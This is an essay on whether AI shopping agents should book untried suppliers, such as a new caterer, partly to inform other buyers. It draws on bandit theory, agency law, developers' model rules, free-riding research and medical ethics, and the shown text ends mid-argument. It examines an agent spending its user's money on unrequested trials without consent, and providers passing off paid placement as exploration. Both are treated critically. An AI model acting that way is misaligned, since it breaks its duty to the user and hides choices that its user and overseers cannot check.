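# Should a user's AI agent try unknown options for the market's sake?

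## What exploration is and why one buyer's trial benefits others

A person asks an AI agent, a program that can search, compare and buy on someone's behalf, to book a caterer for a party of forty. Two available caterers offer the right food within the budget. One has 400 reviews, nearly all good, and the other opened last month and has none. Most people would want the agent to book the caterer with the reviews, which is probably the right choice for this party. But if every agent always makes that choice, nobody finds out whether the new caterer is better, and people who throw parties next year are worse off. The question is whether an agent should ever book the new caterer partly so that others can learn, when its user asked only for a good dinner.

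The *user* is the person the agent chooses for, whom economists and lawyers call the principal. An *incumbent* is an option with an established record or a well-known name, and a *newcomer*, which economists also call an entrant, has little or no record.

Reviews matter here because the agent cannot check some things in advance. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) also uses the example of an agent hiring a caterer, and divides what the customer wants to know into fit and quality. Fit covers cuisine, dietary needs and available dates, which an agent can check by asking. Quality covers taste, execution and reliability, which customers mostly discover by eating the dinner. Economists call a product an *experience good* when buyers can learn its quality only by using it.

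*Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, accepting a worse expected result now. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on present information. If the agent has good grounds to expect a better dinner from the new caterer, booking it is exploitation, even if the caterer has no reviews.

The standard mathematical model of this trade-off is the *bandit problem*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a decision-maker who picks one option per round and sees only that option's payoff. Each option's payoffs follow a fixed distribution that the decision-maker does not know. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. The original application was medical trials, where doctors want to learn which drug works while harming as few patients as possible.

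Theorists score a strategy by its *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with always having chosen the best option. For two options A and B with average payoffs μ_A and μ_B, over T rounds:

R(T) = T × max(μ_A, μ_B) − expected total payoff

Some regret is unavoidable because nobody knows the best option at the start, so the important question is how fast it grows. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) analyses a simple rule that picks between two options at random until the results show with high confidence which is better, then keeps choosing that one. In the worst case, its regret grows roughly with the square root of T, the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only about double the regret. *Greedy choice*, which always picks the option that looks best so far, has no such guarantee because it can settle on the wrong option and keep losing the same amount every round.

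### How a better option stays untried

The simplest case of this comes from Slivkins. Options A and B have fixed payoffs, μ_A and μ_B, that nobody knows yet, and A has the higher expected payoff. The first buyer therefore takes A and tells everyone what it was worth. If μ_A is greater than B's expected payoff, E[μ_B], every later buyer also takes A, and nobody learns more about B. This does harm when μ_B is in fact larger than μ_A, even though each buyer made the best choice for themselves given what they knew.

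Researchers who study recommender systems call B's problem a *cold start*. Nobody chooses B because it has no record, so it can't build one.

A little experience does not always solve the problem. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall a classic example in which every use of an option either succeeds or fails, and each option has been tried once. If the better option happened to fail and the worse one happened to succeed, a greedy chooser who compares averages will always pick the worse one. The worse option's average may fall but never reaches zero, while the better option's average stays at zero because nobody tries it again. A caterer whose first job happened to go badly is in roughly this position.

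Lucier and colleagues find the same trap in a richer model, where customers pay to inspect firms before buying and learn from earlier customers' feedback. In the long run, every firm ends up either "learned", meaning beliefs about it converge to the truth, or "lost", meaning that after some point no customer inspects it again. They simulated markets of 15 firms and 5,000 customers. In every setting where firms were lost, most of the lost firms were worth inspecting but had a run of bad luck early on.

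### A worked example

Put numbers on the two caterers, in dollars of benefit left over after the bill. A dinner from the incumbent is worth 70. The newcomer's dinners are worth 90 with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7, and one trial reveals which. The newcomer's expected value is

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55

so a trial costs 70 − 55 = 15 in expectation. No actual party loses exactly 15. Seven times in ten the guests get a dinner worth 30 less than the one they would have had, and three times in ten they get one worth 20 more.

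If the newcomer proves mediocre, later buyers go back to the incumbent and are no worse off. If it proves very good, each of them gets 90 instead of 70. So the trial adds an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the value of each later purchase.

Someone who throws a single party should therefore not try the newcomer. An office that orders dinner every month should, provided it expects at least three more orders, because three would return 18, which covers the trial's cost of 15, while two would return only 12. Suppose 1,000 other people each throw one party afterwards and hear how the trial went. Together they gain about 6,000 from a trial that cost 15. None of them would have made the trial, because each would have faced the same cost with no later orders to recover it. This benefit to later buyers, for which nobody pays the first buyer, is an *exploration externality*.

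Greedy choice adds 6 to these buyers' expected regret with every purchase. A single trial at the start limits their total expected regret to 21 (a 0.7 chance of one dinner worth 30 less than the better option), however many purchases follow.

The example favors exploration because it assumes that everyone has the same tastes, that one dinner is enough to judge the caterer, that the caterer does not get worse, and that later buyers hear the result. But even if only three of the thousand later buyers heard it, their gain would still exceed the cost. The case for a trial also depends on the newcomer's chance of being very good. At a chance of 0.05, a trial costs 27.50 and gains 1 per later purchase, so it takes 28 informed buyers to justify it. At 0.6, the newcomer's expected value reaches 70 and a trial costs nothing.

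### Exploring for the user and exploring for strangers

For a user who expects to make n later purchases, the net expected cost of the trial is 15 − 6n. That is 15 for the one-off host, 9 for someone with one more party to come, and 3 for someone with two. With three more parties, the user can expect to gain 3. When the user can expect to gain, even an agent acting only in its user's interest should explore. The dispute is over trials that leave the user worse off in expectation and that only strangers' gains could justify.

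In the example, a single repeat buyer, such as an office with three orders to come, could do the exploring for the whole town. But the office does better if someone else goes first, because it then collects 18 on its later orders without paying the 15. Learning from other people's trials without making any yourself is *free riding*, and Slivkins gives it as a reason why even somewhat forward-looking buyers explore too little.

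Real trials are also noisier than the one in the example, which gives even less reason to hope that self-interested exploration will be enough. Banihashem and colleagues study a stream of self-interested buyers who each make several choices in a row, know every earlier buyer's results, and explore whenever it helps their own remaining choices. With two options and a small cost per choice, they prove that for any fixed number of choices per buyer, buyers abandon the better option with positive probability and expected regret grows in proportion to time. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, and that bound shrinks exponentially as each buyer makes more choices. Markets full of frequent buyers may therefore do quite well in practice, but there is no guarantee that their buyers will explore enough.

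### What changes when an agent chooses

Human shoppers have always faced this problem, but delegation changes it, first by letting one model choose for many people. The volumes are still small. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions, and that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. But a few agents place most agent orders. In the week of 23–29 November 2026, Meta's Muse placed 53% of agent orders across Forter's network of merchants, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18% (Forter, *Agentic BFCM*, 2026).

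Concentration matters because it removes accidental trials. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that purchasing agents' mistakes need not distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but that a bias the agents share can. Something similar should hold for trials. Among a thousand human hosts, a few will book the new caterer because it is nearby or because a cousin works there, and their reviews end the cold start. If a thousand hosts rely on one model, there may be no such chance bookings. Some variety remains between models, since in the experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), different models gave the same eight products very different market shares.

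The same concentration could also make exploration easier to organise. A provider whose agent serves all 1,001 hosts and collects their feedback can weigh the 6,000 against the 15, which no single host has reason to do. One host must still risk a bad dinner. The provider resembles the platform in Slivkins's chapter, which knows more than any one user and can use that knowledge to recommend trials that users will accept.

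Users also do not see the options their agent passed over. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes an agent that buys insurance and leaves the customer unable to tell whether it found the best offer. Someone who scrolls past the unreviewed caterer knows that it exists, but someone who delegates the choice cannot tell when the agent ignores a newcomer or tries one at the user's expense. Sometimes a store narrows the options before the agent starts. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them.

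An agent can inspect far more options than a person would. This gives it power over which options get attention, because, as *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) notes, there can easily be more candidates than a user can examine. Inspecting more options should also help newcomers. Lucier and colleagues prove that lowering search costs, with the depth of inspection unchanged, can enlarge but never shrink the set of firms that buyers end up knowing accurately. At the lowest search costs in their simulations, nearly all the firms survived. The benefit of more thorough inspection is less certain. When agents ran every check before buying, an average of 13.3 of the 15 firms survived if the platform recorded which check a firm had failed, but only 6.7 if it recorded just whether the firm had passed.

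Inspecting an option is different from trying it, however. An agent can easily ask the new caterer about nut allergies and still not know whether the food is any good. Agents also don't always inspect as many options as they could. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, regardless of how many the search returned.

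### Four answers

Few authors have discussed AI agents in these terms, and much of the reasoning comes from older work on bandit problems, recommender systems, agency law and market entry. How much agents favour incumbents is a question for experiments, but anyone who thinks agents might neglect newcomers has to say who, if anyone, should bear the burden of preventing it.

One answer is that the agent should serve only its user, and explore only when the benefit to that user's later choices outweighs what the user gives up. Another is that agents should each do a share of the exploring, because every user relies on a record that somebody had to create. A third is that trials are worth making, but that newcomers who want customers and platforms that profit from a well-stocked market should pay for them. Finally, some of the theory suggests that nobody needs to explore on purpose, because users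 differ enough in what they want that ordinary self-interested choices will give newcomers their chance.

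## The case that an agent should serve only its user

People who book their own caterer owe nothing to future hosts. They can read 400 reviews, hire the caterer they describe and never write a review themselves, and nobody would say they had wronged a new caterer. If a person has no duty to try unknown options when choosing alone, it is hard to see how handing the choice to an AI agent could create one.

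A strictly loyal agent would still try a new caterer for an office that orders every month, because the office can use what it learns in later orders. It should also try one for a host who enjoys giving new businesses a chance, because that is part of what the host wants. When two caterers look equally good, the agent can choose the newcomer without expecting a worse result for its user. Otherwise, it must not book a caterer it expects to be worse for a host who is ordering only once, even if a thousand strangers would learn from the result.

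An agent that may spend its user's money on estimated benefits to strangers also can't be held accountable when those estimates are wrong. The host can judge whether the dinner was good but can't check a claim that strangers gained 6,000 from it, because that figure depends on how many people throw parties, how many of them hear about the trial and how similar their tastes are.

### What agency law would require

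Brokers, buyers and party planners already work under rules about whose interests they serve. American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

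Section 8.01 sets out the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 bars the agent from profiting from the relationship without the principal's consent, as Varsity Tutors explains in a guide to the US bar exam. An agent that books the new caterer for strangers' sake is disloyal even though it makes no profit. The teaching site Sophia quotes a comment from the Restatement under which an agent may not, without consent, use its position or the principal's property "for the agent's own purposes or for the benefit of another." A human party planner who knowingly booked the worse bet to inform the rest of the town would breach that rule. A wonderful dinner would not necessarily excuse the planner, because courts can make a disloyal agent give up fees or profits even when the principal lost nothing.

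The same comment covers nonpublic information that the agent learns on the job. A trial helps strangers only if they hear how it went, and what happened at a private party is plausibly nonpublic. The planner would then need the host's consent both to make the booking and to pass on the result.

Under section 8.06, conduct that would otherwise be disloyal is permissible if the principal consents and the agent has acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must cover either a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. For example, a planner may hire a new caterer without breaching her duty if she tells the client that the caterer is new, that the dinner will probably be a little worse and that other clients would benefit from the trial, and the client agrees.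 A line in the terms of service about "improving recommendations" would hardly count as disclosure of those facts. The rule therefore leaves room for agents that explain the sacrifice and ask first.

All this applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. A disappointed host could not sue the model for disloyalty, and the obligations of the company behind it would depend on contracts and consumer law. Hadfield and Koh expect that AI agents will need new liability and agency rules. Still, the usual reason for the duty of loyalty applies, because principals cannot watch everything an AI agent does. A host who never sees the rejected caterers can check even less than most principals can.

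Someone who favours exploration could reply that human agents also have duties to third parties. A planner may not defraud a caterer on a client's behalf, for example. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that the law lets principals act through agents but does not let them escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. But that principle gives the host the same responsibilities as someone who books in person, who would not be liable for ignoring an unreviewed caterer. It stops the agent from harming others for the host's benefit, but it does not require the host to risk a bad meal so that other people can learn about the caterer.

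The reply is a stronger objection to the provider than to the host. One host's caution barely affects the market, while a provider's rule for choosing caterers may determine thousands of bookings. If anyone has a duty to see that newcomers get tried, it more plausibly falls on the provider than on the host, though the provider would still need a way to meet it without secretly spending the host's money.

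### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published rules come close to the loyal view. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model may pursue only goals that follow from applicable instructions, which can come from OpenAI, the product's developer or the user. The goals it may not add include earning revenue for OpenAI and enforcing morality. Learning about caterers for the public's benefit is not on that list, but the *Model Spec* also says that a model "should never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed," even though it should keep OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity in mind when it interprets the rules. Booking a caterer who is probably worse so that strangers can learn from the result closely fits what this passage forbids.

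OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against training models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone on a very broad scale. The passage concerns obedience to instructions, but a similar worry applies to shopping, since somebody would have to decide how much of each user's money to spend on informing the market.

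The rules on autonomy matter more in practice. OpenAI wants the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The model needs approval to go beyond that scope even when this seems best for the user, so it presumably also needs approval when it doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model confirms the dates, the hotel's location and a budget of $4,000 before booking anything. It could also confirm whether the user is willing to try new suppliers.

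These rules also leave openings for exploration. Models should assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that users weakly prefer the general flourishing of humanity. That seems enough to justify breaking a tie in the newcomer's favour but not giving up 15, because the assumption may never override what the user asked for. A developer's instructions also outrank the user's. In another example, a store's assistant steers customers toward the store's own products, as the store instructed. A developer could probably tell its agent to explore in much the same way, so the Model Spec rules out exploration on the model's own initiative more firmly than exploration that a company orders. OpenAI announced no change to these rules when it later updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

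Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for from the people whose interests it should only take into account. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests. Next year's hosts are not in the conversation, so they can hardly have a stronger claim to representation than the other side does.

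Two further passages support the loyal view. Claude should not pursue "hidden agendas," which rules out secret trials. It should also hold actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than actions it was told to take. Askell and colleagues compare a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so on the client's instructions, and consider the first more culpable. An agent that spends the host's budget on an unrequested trial resembles the first adviser, though much less is at stake.

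Other passages count against serving only the user. Anthropic wants Claude's work to be good for society as well as for users, and lists "societal benefits from innovation and progress" among the values Claude should weigh. When users' interests conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should try to do what is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes. The passage on scale is the most useful to a defender of exploration. Because many people send Claude similar requests, Askell and colleagues suggest treating its responses as policies and imagining a thousand users sending the same message. If the policy is always to book the caterer with reviews, the new caterer stays untried.

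The contractor appears in a discussion of avoiding harm, and safety codes do not oblige a contractor to test new bricks at a client's expense for the good of the trade. The list of values is also mainly a guide to requests that might do harm. These passages therefore allow Claude to consider exploration, but Claude would need to stretch them to justify giving up a user's 15 without asking. Neither company discusses the unreviewed caterer or a similar case, and both describe how they want models to behave, which models do not always do. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time.

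### The cost falls on someone who did not agree to it

The expected cost of 15 is an average, and the new caterer's dinner at any one party will probably be a disappointment. That is an annoyance at an office lunch, but at a golden wedding it may be the only thing anyone remembers. Doctors ask patients before enrolling them in a medical trial, but an agent that quietly tries a new caterer doesn't ask the host.

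The burden might also fall on the wrong people. A provider that tries to minimize the dollar cost of exploration will tend to run its trials on small orders, where a disappointing result wastes less money. Small orders often come from people with little to spend, who may feel the loss of 30 dollars more than a large firm would feel the loss of 300. Poorer users could therefore end up testing suppliers for richer ones.

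An agent that books the newcomer for the sake of others needs the host's consent, because the host bears the risk while the expected reward goes to somebody else. Booking the incumbent is also risky, and the host did not approve that risk in detail either, but the agent takes it for the host's benefit.

A better reply is that later buyers never consented either. They inherit whatever record earlier buyers left, and that record may be poor if every agent serves only its own user. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, argue that assistants should be judged by their effect on the whole market, including people who do not use them. They simulated car rental markets with 200 customers, half of whom received an assistant that could cancel a pre-selected extra. Sellers might have made up the lost fees by charging everyone else more, and a simpler model had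 forecast that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more per day. Across 30 markets, Huang and Xiao measured a change of $0.38, which they could not distinguish from zero, while assistant users still saved $8.70 a day after sellers had adjusted their prices.

Assistants that served only their users did no detectable harm to bystanders in this case. The result is little evidence about new sellers, because the same six sellers supplied each market throughout. Even if loyal agents do leave strangers little useful information, that is different from taking something from them. The consent objection looks sound for a one-off user whom nobody asked. It is weaker for a frequent buyer who recovers some of the loss, and it does not apply to a user who has agreed.

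### Exploration as a cover for paid placement

The company that runs the agent has interests of its own. It could take money from the new caterer, book the caterer for hundreds of hosts and tell anyone who complains that it was exploring. A host would have no way to check, because honest exploration would also have led to an unfamiliar caterer and, seven times in ten, a worse dinner.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when companies learn to exploit a shopping agent. Six sellers of different quality competed on a platform that could rank them by quality, by payment or by a mixture. The agent gave each product a score:

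score = value placed on quality − weight placed on price + bias

The bias term stood for known weaknesses of language models, such as favouring products at the top of a list. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers each learned by trial and error what earned them most, without communicating. Consumer surplus, the quality of the purchased product minus its price, ended up 37.1% lower than in a market with honest rankings and no manipulation. When rankings depended on payment, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

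The agent in the simulation was a formula calibrated to measurements of real models, and nobody claimed it was exploring. But the formula shows why exploration would work as a pretext. A common way to solve a bandit problem is to add a bonus to the score of any option with little history. That bonus would enter the sum at the same point as the bias, so someone who sees only the final choice could not tell whether the caterer got extra points for being new or for paying.

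An auditor with access to many bookings could better distinguish honest exploration from paid placement. Honest exploration includes newcomers who pay nothing, and it ends once a newcomer has clearly proved mediocre. Paid placement continues despite bad results for as long as the seller keeps paying. Affonso also found that sellers' manipulation alone raised consumer surplus by 9.6% when the platform ranked by quality, partly because better sellers could afford more of it. The greater danger came from whoever controlled the ranking, so an auditor would know to look there.

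Even if exploration were banned, a company that sells placement could always claim that the paid option suits the user better. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but outsiders would have trouble verifying this whether or not its agents explored. A ban would still help with enforcement, because every logged choice of an option that the agent itself rated as worse for the user would be a violation. If exploration were allowed, each such choice would need an explanation, and a dishonest provider could say it was exploration.

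### Whether users would leave an agent that explores

A practical argument is that competition could drive out agents that explore for the market's sake. If one agent sometimes books an option it expects to be worse for the public good and another never does, users will prefer the second. They can still read the reviews that the first agent's users leave after disappointing dinners. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. In this case that dependence rewards free riders, who bandit theorists have shown can do very well. Users of downloadable models could also modify the agent to stop it exploring. OpenAI relies on similar competitive pressure when it gives developers wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose business.

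The caterer example suggests the pressure could be slight. Suppose one provider serves all 1,001 hosts and needs a single trial. Before anyone knows whose party comes first, each host's share of the expected cost is $15 ÷ 1,001, or about a cent and a half. Few people would switch agents over that. In a pool of ten hosts, the share is $1.50, which someone might notice.

A provider could also share trial results only among its own users. With ten hosts, one trial costs $15 and brings the other nine an expected $54, so each host can expect to be $3.90 better off than someone whose agent always books the incumbent. Competition would then favour the agent that explores, at least among users who choose a provider before they know their place in the queue. But people outside the pool would not learn the results, and the original argument for exploring was that it would benefit strangers.

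The argument also fits awkwardly with the worry about pretexts. If users can't detect that their agent is sacrificing their interests, they won't leave because of it. If the provider tells them, those who stay have at least had the chance to object. A provider that hides it risks exposure, and a news story about an agent that used someone's golden wedding as an experiment could cost the provider far more than a cent and a half per user. A provider that plans to explore therefore has a commercial reason to tell users in advance.

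Competition among agents is also not very strong so far. A few agents place most of the orders, so a user who dislikes how one behaves has few popular alternatives. Hadfield and Koh leave open the question of which kinds of agents the market will favor. The pressure against exploring should be greatest where results are public, switching is easy and the same users keep getting the bad dinners.

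## The case that agents should do a share of the exploring

A loyal agent picks the incumbent caterer because it has 400 reviews, but it has those reviews only because somebody once hired it when it had none. An agent that always leaves the first booking to others relies on the kind of record it never helps create. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, and philosophers and medical ethicists have long disagreed about whether people have a duty to contribute in similar cases.

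### Why self-interested buyers explore too little

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem from one decision-maker to many, who all face the same options and learn from one another's trials. Information then becomes a public good, and each player would rather let others do the exploring. But Bolton and Harris also found what they call the encouragement effect, in which a player may explore more now because this leads others to explore sooner, and their results are useful to the first player.

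A simpler model by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, makes the free riding easier to measure. Players divide their time between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good one produces successes at random times and a bad one never does. The first success therefore settles the question, and every stretch without one makes all the players more pessimistic. A group of N players who cooperate should give up on the risky option once their estimate of the chance that it is good falls to

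p = ρv₀ / [(ρ + N)(v₁ − v₀) + ρv₀]

Here v₀ is the safe payoff, v₁ is the average payoff of a good risky option, and ρ is large when players are impatient or successes are rare. For the two caterers, we subtract the mediocre dinner's value of 40 from the value of every dinner, which makes v₀ 30 and v₁ 50. If ρ is 1, a regular buyer acting alone should give up on the newcomer when its chance of being very good falls to 43%. Ten regular buyers who cooperate should keep trying it until the chance falls to 12%.

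Ten self-interested buyers who all follow the same strategy stop exploring at 43%, just as a single buyer would. Keller and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium, the total amount of exploration before everyone gives up doesn't depend on the number of buyers. At the running example's starting chance of 30%, ten buyers would try the newcomer if they cooperated, but not if each acted out of self-interest. Each self-interested buyer wants to stop sooner than the group should because, at the group's best stopping point, one more trial is worth only a tenth of its cost to the buyer who makes it.

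The same model gives some support to agents doing a share of the exploring. In some other equilibria, players take turns exploring, and the more equally they divide the burden, the faster they learn and the better they do as a group. If they swap roles often enough, they can get close to the right total amount of exploration, though they still get there too slowly.

Later work makes the free riding look less inevitable. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, found that the encouragement effect returns when one success does not settle whether an option is good. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, showed that the free riding depends largely on assuming that players react only to their current beliefs and not to who explored before. If players can react to past behaviour, they can all explore on the understanding that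 everyone stops as soon as one of them shirks. This threat can remove the inefficiency completely when evidence arrives gradually, but only partly when single successes are very informative. It is unlikely to sway someone who throws one party, since that person has no later orders to lose. A few large providers that watch each other for years are much more like the players in this model.

People in laboratory experiments free ride, but they still explore. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had groups of two or three play the game of Keller and colleagues. In some groups the risky option had the same quality for everyone. In others each person's risky option was independent, so participants could learn nothing from other people's results. At the levels of pessimism where free riding should appear, participants spent about 51% of their time on the risky option when they could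 learn from each other and about 78% when they could not. They still earned more when they could learn from each other (1,420 against 981 in groups of three).

Pairs did better in a study by Brütt (2025), *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, where one partner's breakthrough paid both of them. They explored more when they worked on the same project and when each could see the other's effort, which Brütt attributes to leading by example and norms of high effort. Two hosts who use the same caterer don't share a payoff in this way, so Hoelzemann and Klein's results are probably the better guide to shopping.

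Evidence about language models is limited. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) ran groups of ten agents that each pursued their own reward over 100 rounds with 25 options. When agents built on GPT-OSS-20B could see their peers' choices, they quickly settled on far fewer options and earned about 21% less than agents working alone. Copying still made sense for each agent, because the copied option was better than the best one it had found itself in 93% of comparable choices. Agents built on two other models earned about the same whether or not they could see their peers' choices.

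Jha and colleagues then tested something close to a compulsory share of exploring. In a random 15% of turns, agents could not look at their peers and had to pick an option that was new to them. The GPT-OSS agents tried slightly more options, but none of the three models reliably beat agents who worked alone under the same rule. A simple algorithm for deciding when to look at peers did gain from them, so the peers' information was useful. These are small models, and stronger ones may use that information better, but requiring agents to explore does little good if they handle the results badly.

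Letting agents see one another's contributions might not help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of another small model play a game in which each could contribute to a common pool or keep its money. The group did best when agents couldn't see what each of the others had given, because agents that could see this mainly copied low contributions. In a separate game about discovering an unknown option, the group earned more when agents saw more of each other's choices. But exploring in that game earned the explorer 16, compared with 10 for the safe choice, so the result is little evidence of whether agents would accept a loss for others.

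### How much a free rider saves

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares a player who learns alone with one who watches that player. Both choose repeatedly among the same options and have the same tastes, and each option's payoffs vary around a fixed average. If the lone learner uses a strategy that works reasonably well on every such problem, its regret must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because it has to keep checking the options that look worse. The watcher can keep total regret below a constant, however long the game goes on.

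The theorem holds under either of two conditions on the player who does the exploring:

- With high probability, the explorer has tried every option at least γ ln t times, and the free rider can see the payoffs. The constant γ must be greater than 2 ln 2/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best averages, so close contests need more trials.
- The explorer's average loss per round becomes as small as you like, with a probability that approaches 1 fast enough. In this case the free rider doesn't need to see any payoffs. It simply picks whatever the explorer has picked most often.

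Under the second, more surprising condition, a regular buyer who could see only which caterer a sensible office hires most often would do almost as well in the long run as someone who always knew the best caterer. Standard bandit algorithms that give a bonus to little-tried options can meet both conditions.

Free riding is harder when tastes differ. Jung and colleagues show that the free rider may need to know both the explorers' tastes and how much they enjoyed each option. If it lacks either one, its regret can again grow with the logarithm of t. A vegetarian host who sees an office of steak lovers rehire the same caterer learns very little. Even with full information, their result that free riding works requires the free rider's tastes to be a suitable mixture of the explorers'.

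The title calls free riding unfair, but the mathematics doesn't establish that. The explorer in the model ignores the other players and has the same regret whether or not anyone is watching, so the free rider takes nothing from it. But the free rider can't recommend its strategy to everyone, because if all the players wait to copy someone else's choices, there are no informed choices to copy.

Because regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of purchases, people could also lose much less by sharing the exploring. Suppose 1,000 people with the same tastes each make 1,000 purchases. If they learn separately, each person's regret is roughly proportional to ln 1,000, or 6.9, which adds up to 6,900 for the group. If they pool their results and learn as one buyer making a million purchases, the whole group's regret is roughly proportional to ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, about a five-hundredth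 as much. This is probably the best argument for agents doing a share of the exploring, at least in markets where people want similar things.

### Whether using reviews creates a debt

The usual moral argument against free riding comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In his 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept the rules have a right to expect others who have benefited to keep them too. In the 1960s, John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has accepted its benefits. By this argument, a host who relies on other people's trials when shopping owes some trials in return.

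Robert Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining the street. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening from your window.

This objection is weaker against reviews than against broadcasts. The host's agent looks for reviews and could ignore them, so the host accepts the benefit rather than merely receiving it. This is a little less clear when the host never asks how the agent chooses and so may not know that it reads reviews, though most people who use such an agent could guess that it does.

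A bigger problem is that there isn't much of a joint enterprise. The incumbent's first customers were not following a rule to test new caterers. Perhaps they chose the caterer because it was cheap or the only one free that weekend. If they expected the best dinner they could get, they gave up nothing for later hosts. But Hart's argument concerns people who accepted a restriction and want others to accept it too.

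Those customers did write reviews for others. A host who leaves an honest review after every party returns the favor in a few minutes. Accepting a dinner that will probably be worse is a much larger contribution, and few of them knowingly made it. Fair play is therefore a stronger argument for a duty to report results than for a duty to try unknown options.

A provider could openly set up a joint enterprise in which users agree to let their agents occasionally try a newcomer in exchange for the results of everyone else's trials. A user who joined and used those results but blocked every trial of their own would be free riding in Hart's sense. Nozick's objection would not apply, because the user asked for the benefit on those terms.

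Even if there is a debt, the user owes it, not the agent. An assistant who knows that her employer owes a friend a dinner still asks him before booking a restaurant and charging it to his card. The duty of loyalty would require an AI agent to ask the user first too.

### The comparison with medical research

Medical ethicists have had a similar argument about whether patients should take part in research. In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005), John Harris defended a duty to do so, partly because research prevents serious harm and partly because it is unfair to accept the benefits of past research without contributing. In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), G. Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer defended an obligation to take part on the grounds that medical knowledge is a public good. They argued that people should participate unless they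 have a good reason not to, whereas people now assume that they need a good reason to participate. The equivalent for a shopping agent would be a setting that allows some exploration unless the user turns it off.

*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), by Ruth Faden and colleagues, describes a health system that learns continuously from ordinary treatment, much as an AI provider could learn from ordinary purchases. The framework obliges patients to contribute to the common purpose of improving care, but it also obliges clinicians to give each patient the best care they can. It is a good model for collecting results from purchases that users would make anyway, but it gives much less support to booking a dinner that the agent expects to be worse.

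Many medical trials avoid this problem because experts don't know which treatment is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. A patient assigned to the new drug therefore isn't expected to do worse. The new caterer is different because the agent has already worked out that the host should expect to do worse by trying it.

Medical research also has higher stakes. Harris's first argument depends on saving people from illness and death, while finding a better caterer only spares them a dull meal. A finding about a drug can guide treatment in many countries for decades, while a finding about a caterer is useful in one town until the cook leaves. Ethics committees also review medical trials in advance, and nothing comparable exists for purchases.

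Low stakes make it easier to justify asking people to explore, since a poor lunch is a smaller risk than harm to their health. But low stakes don't justify exploring without asking. Companies that stand to profit from a new drug usually pay for its trials, which suggests that the new caterer might pay for a trial of its food.

### The argument from scale

A provider can leave aside what its users owe to strangers and look only at what they gain from each other. In the running example, one trial costs 15 and adds an expected 6 to each later purchase. If a provider's users make up a share s of the next 1,000 buyers, and all of them hear the result, together they gain 6,000s. They come out ahead as a group when

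6,000s > 15, or s > 0.0025

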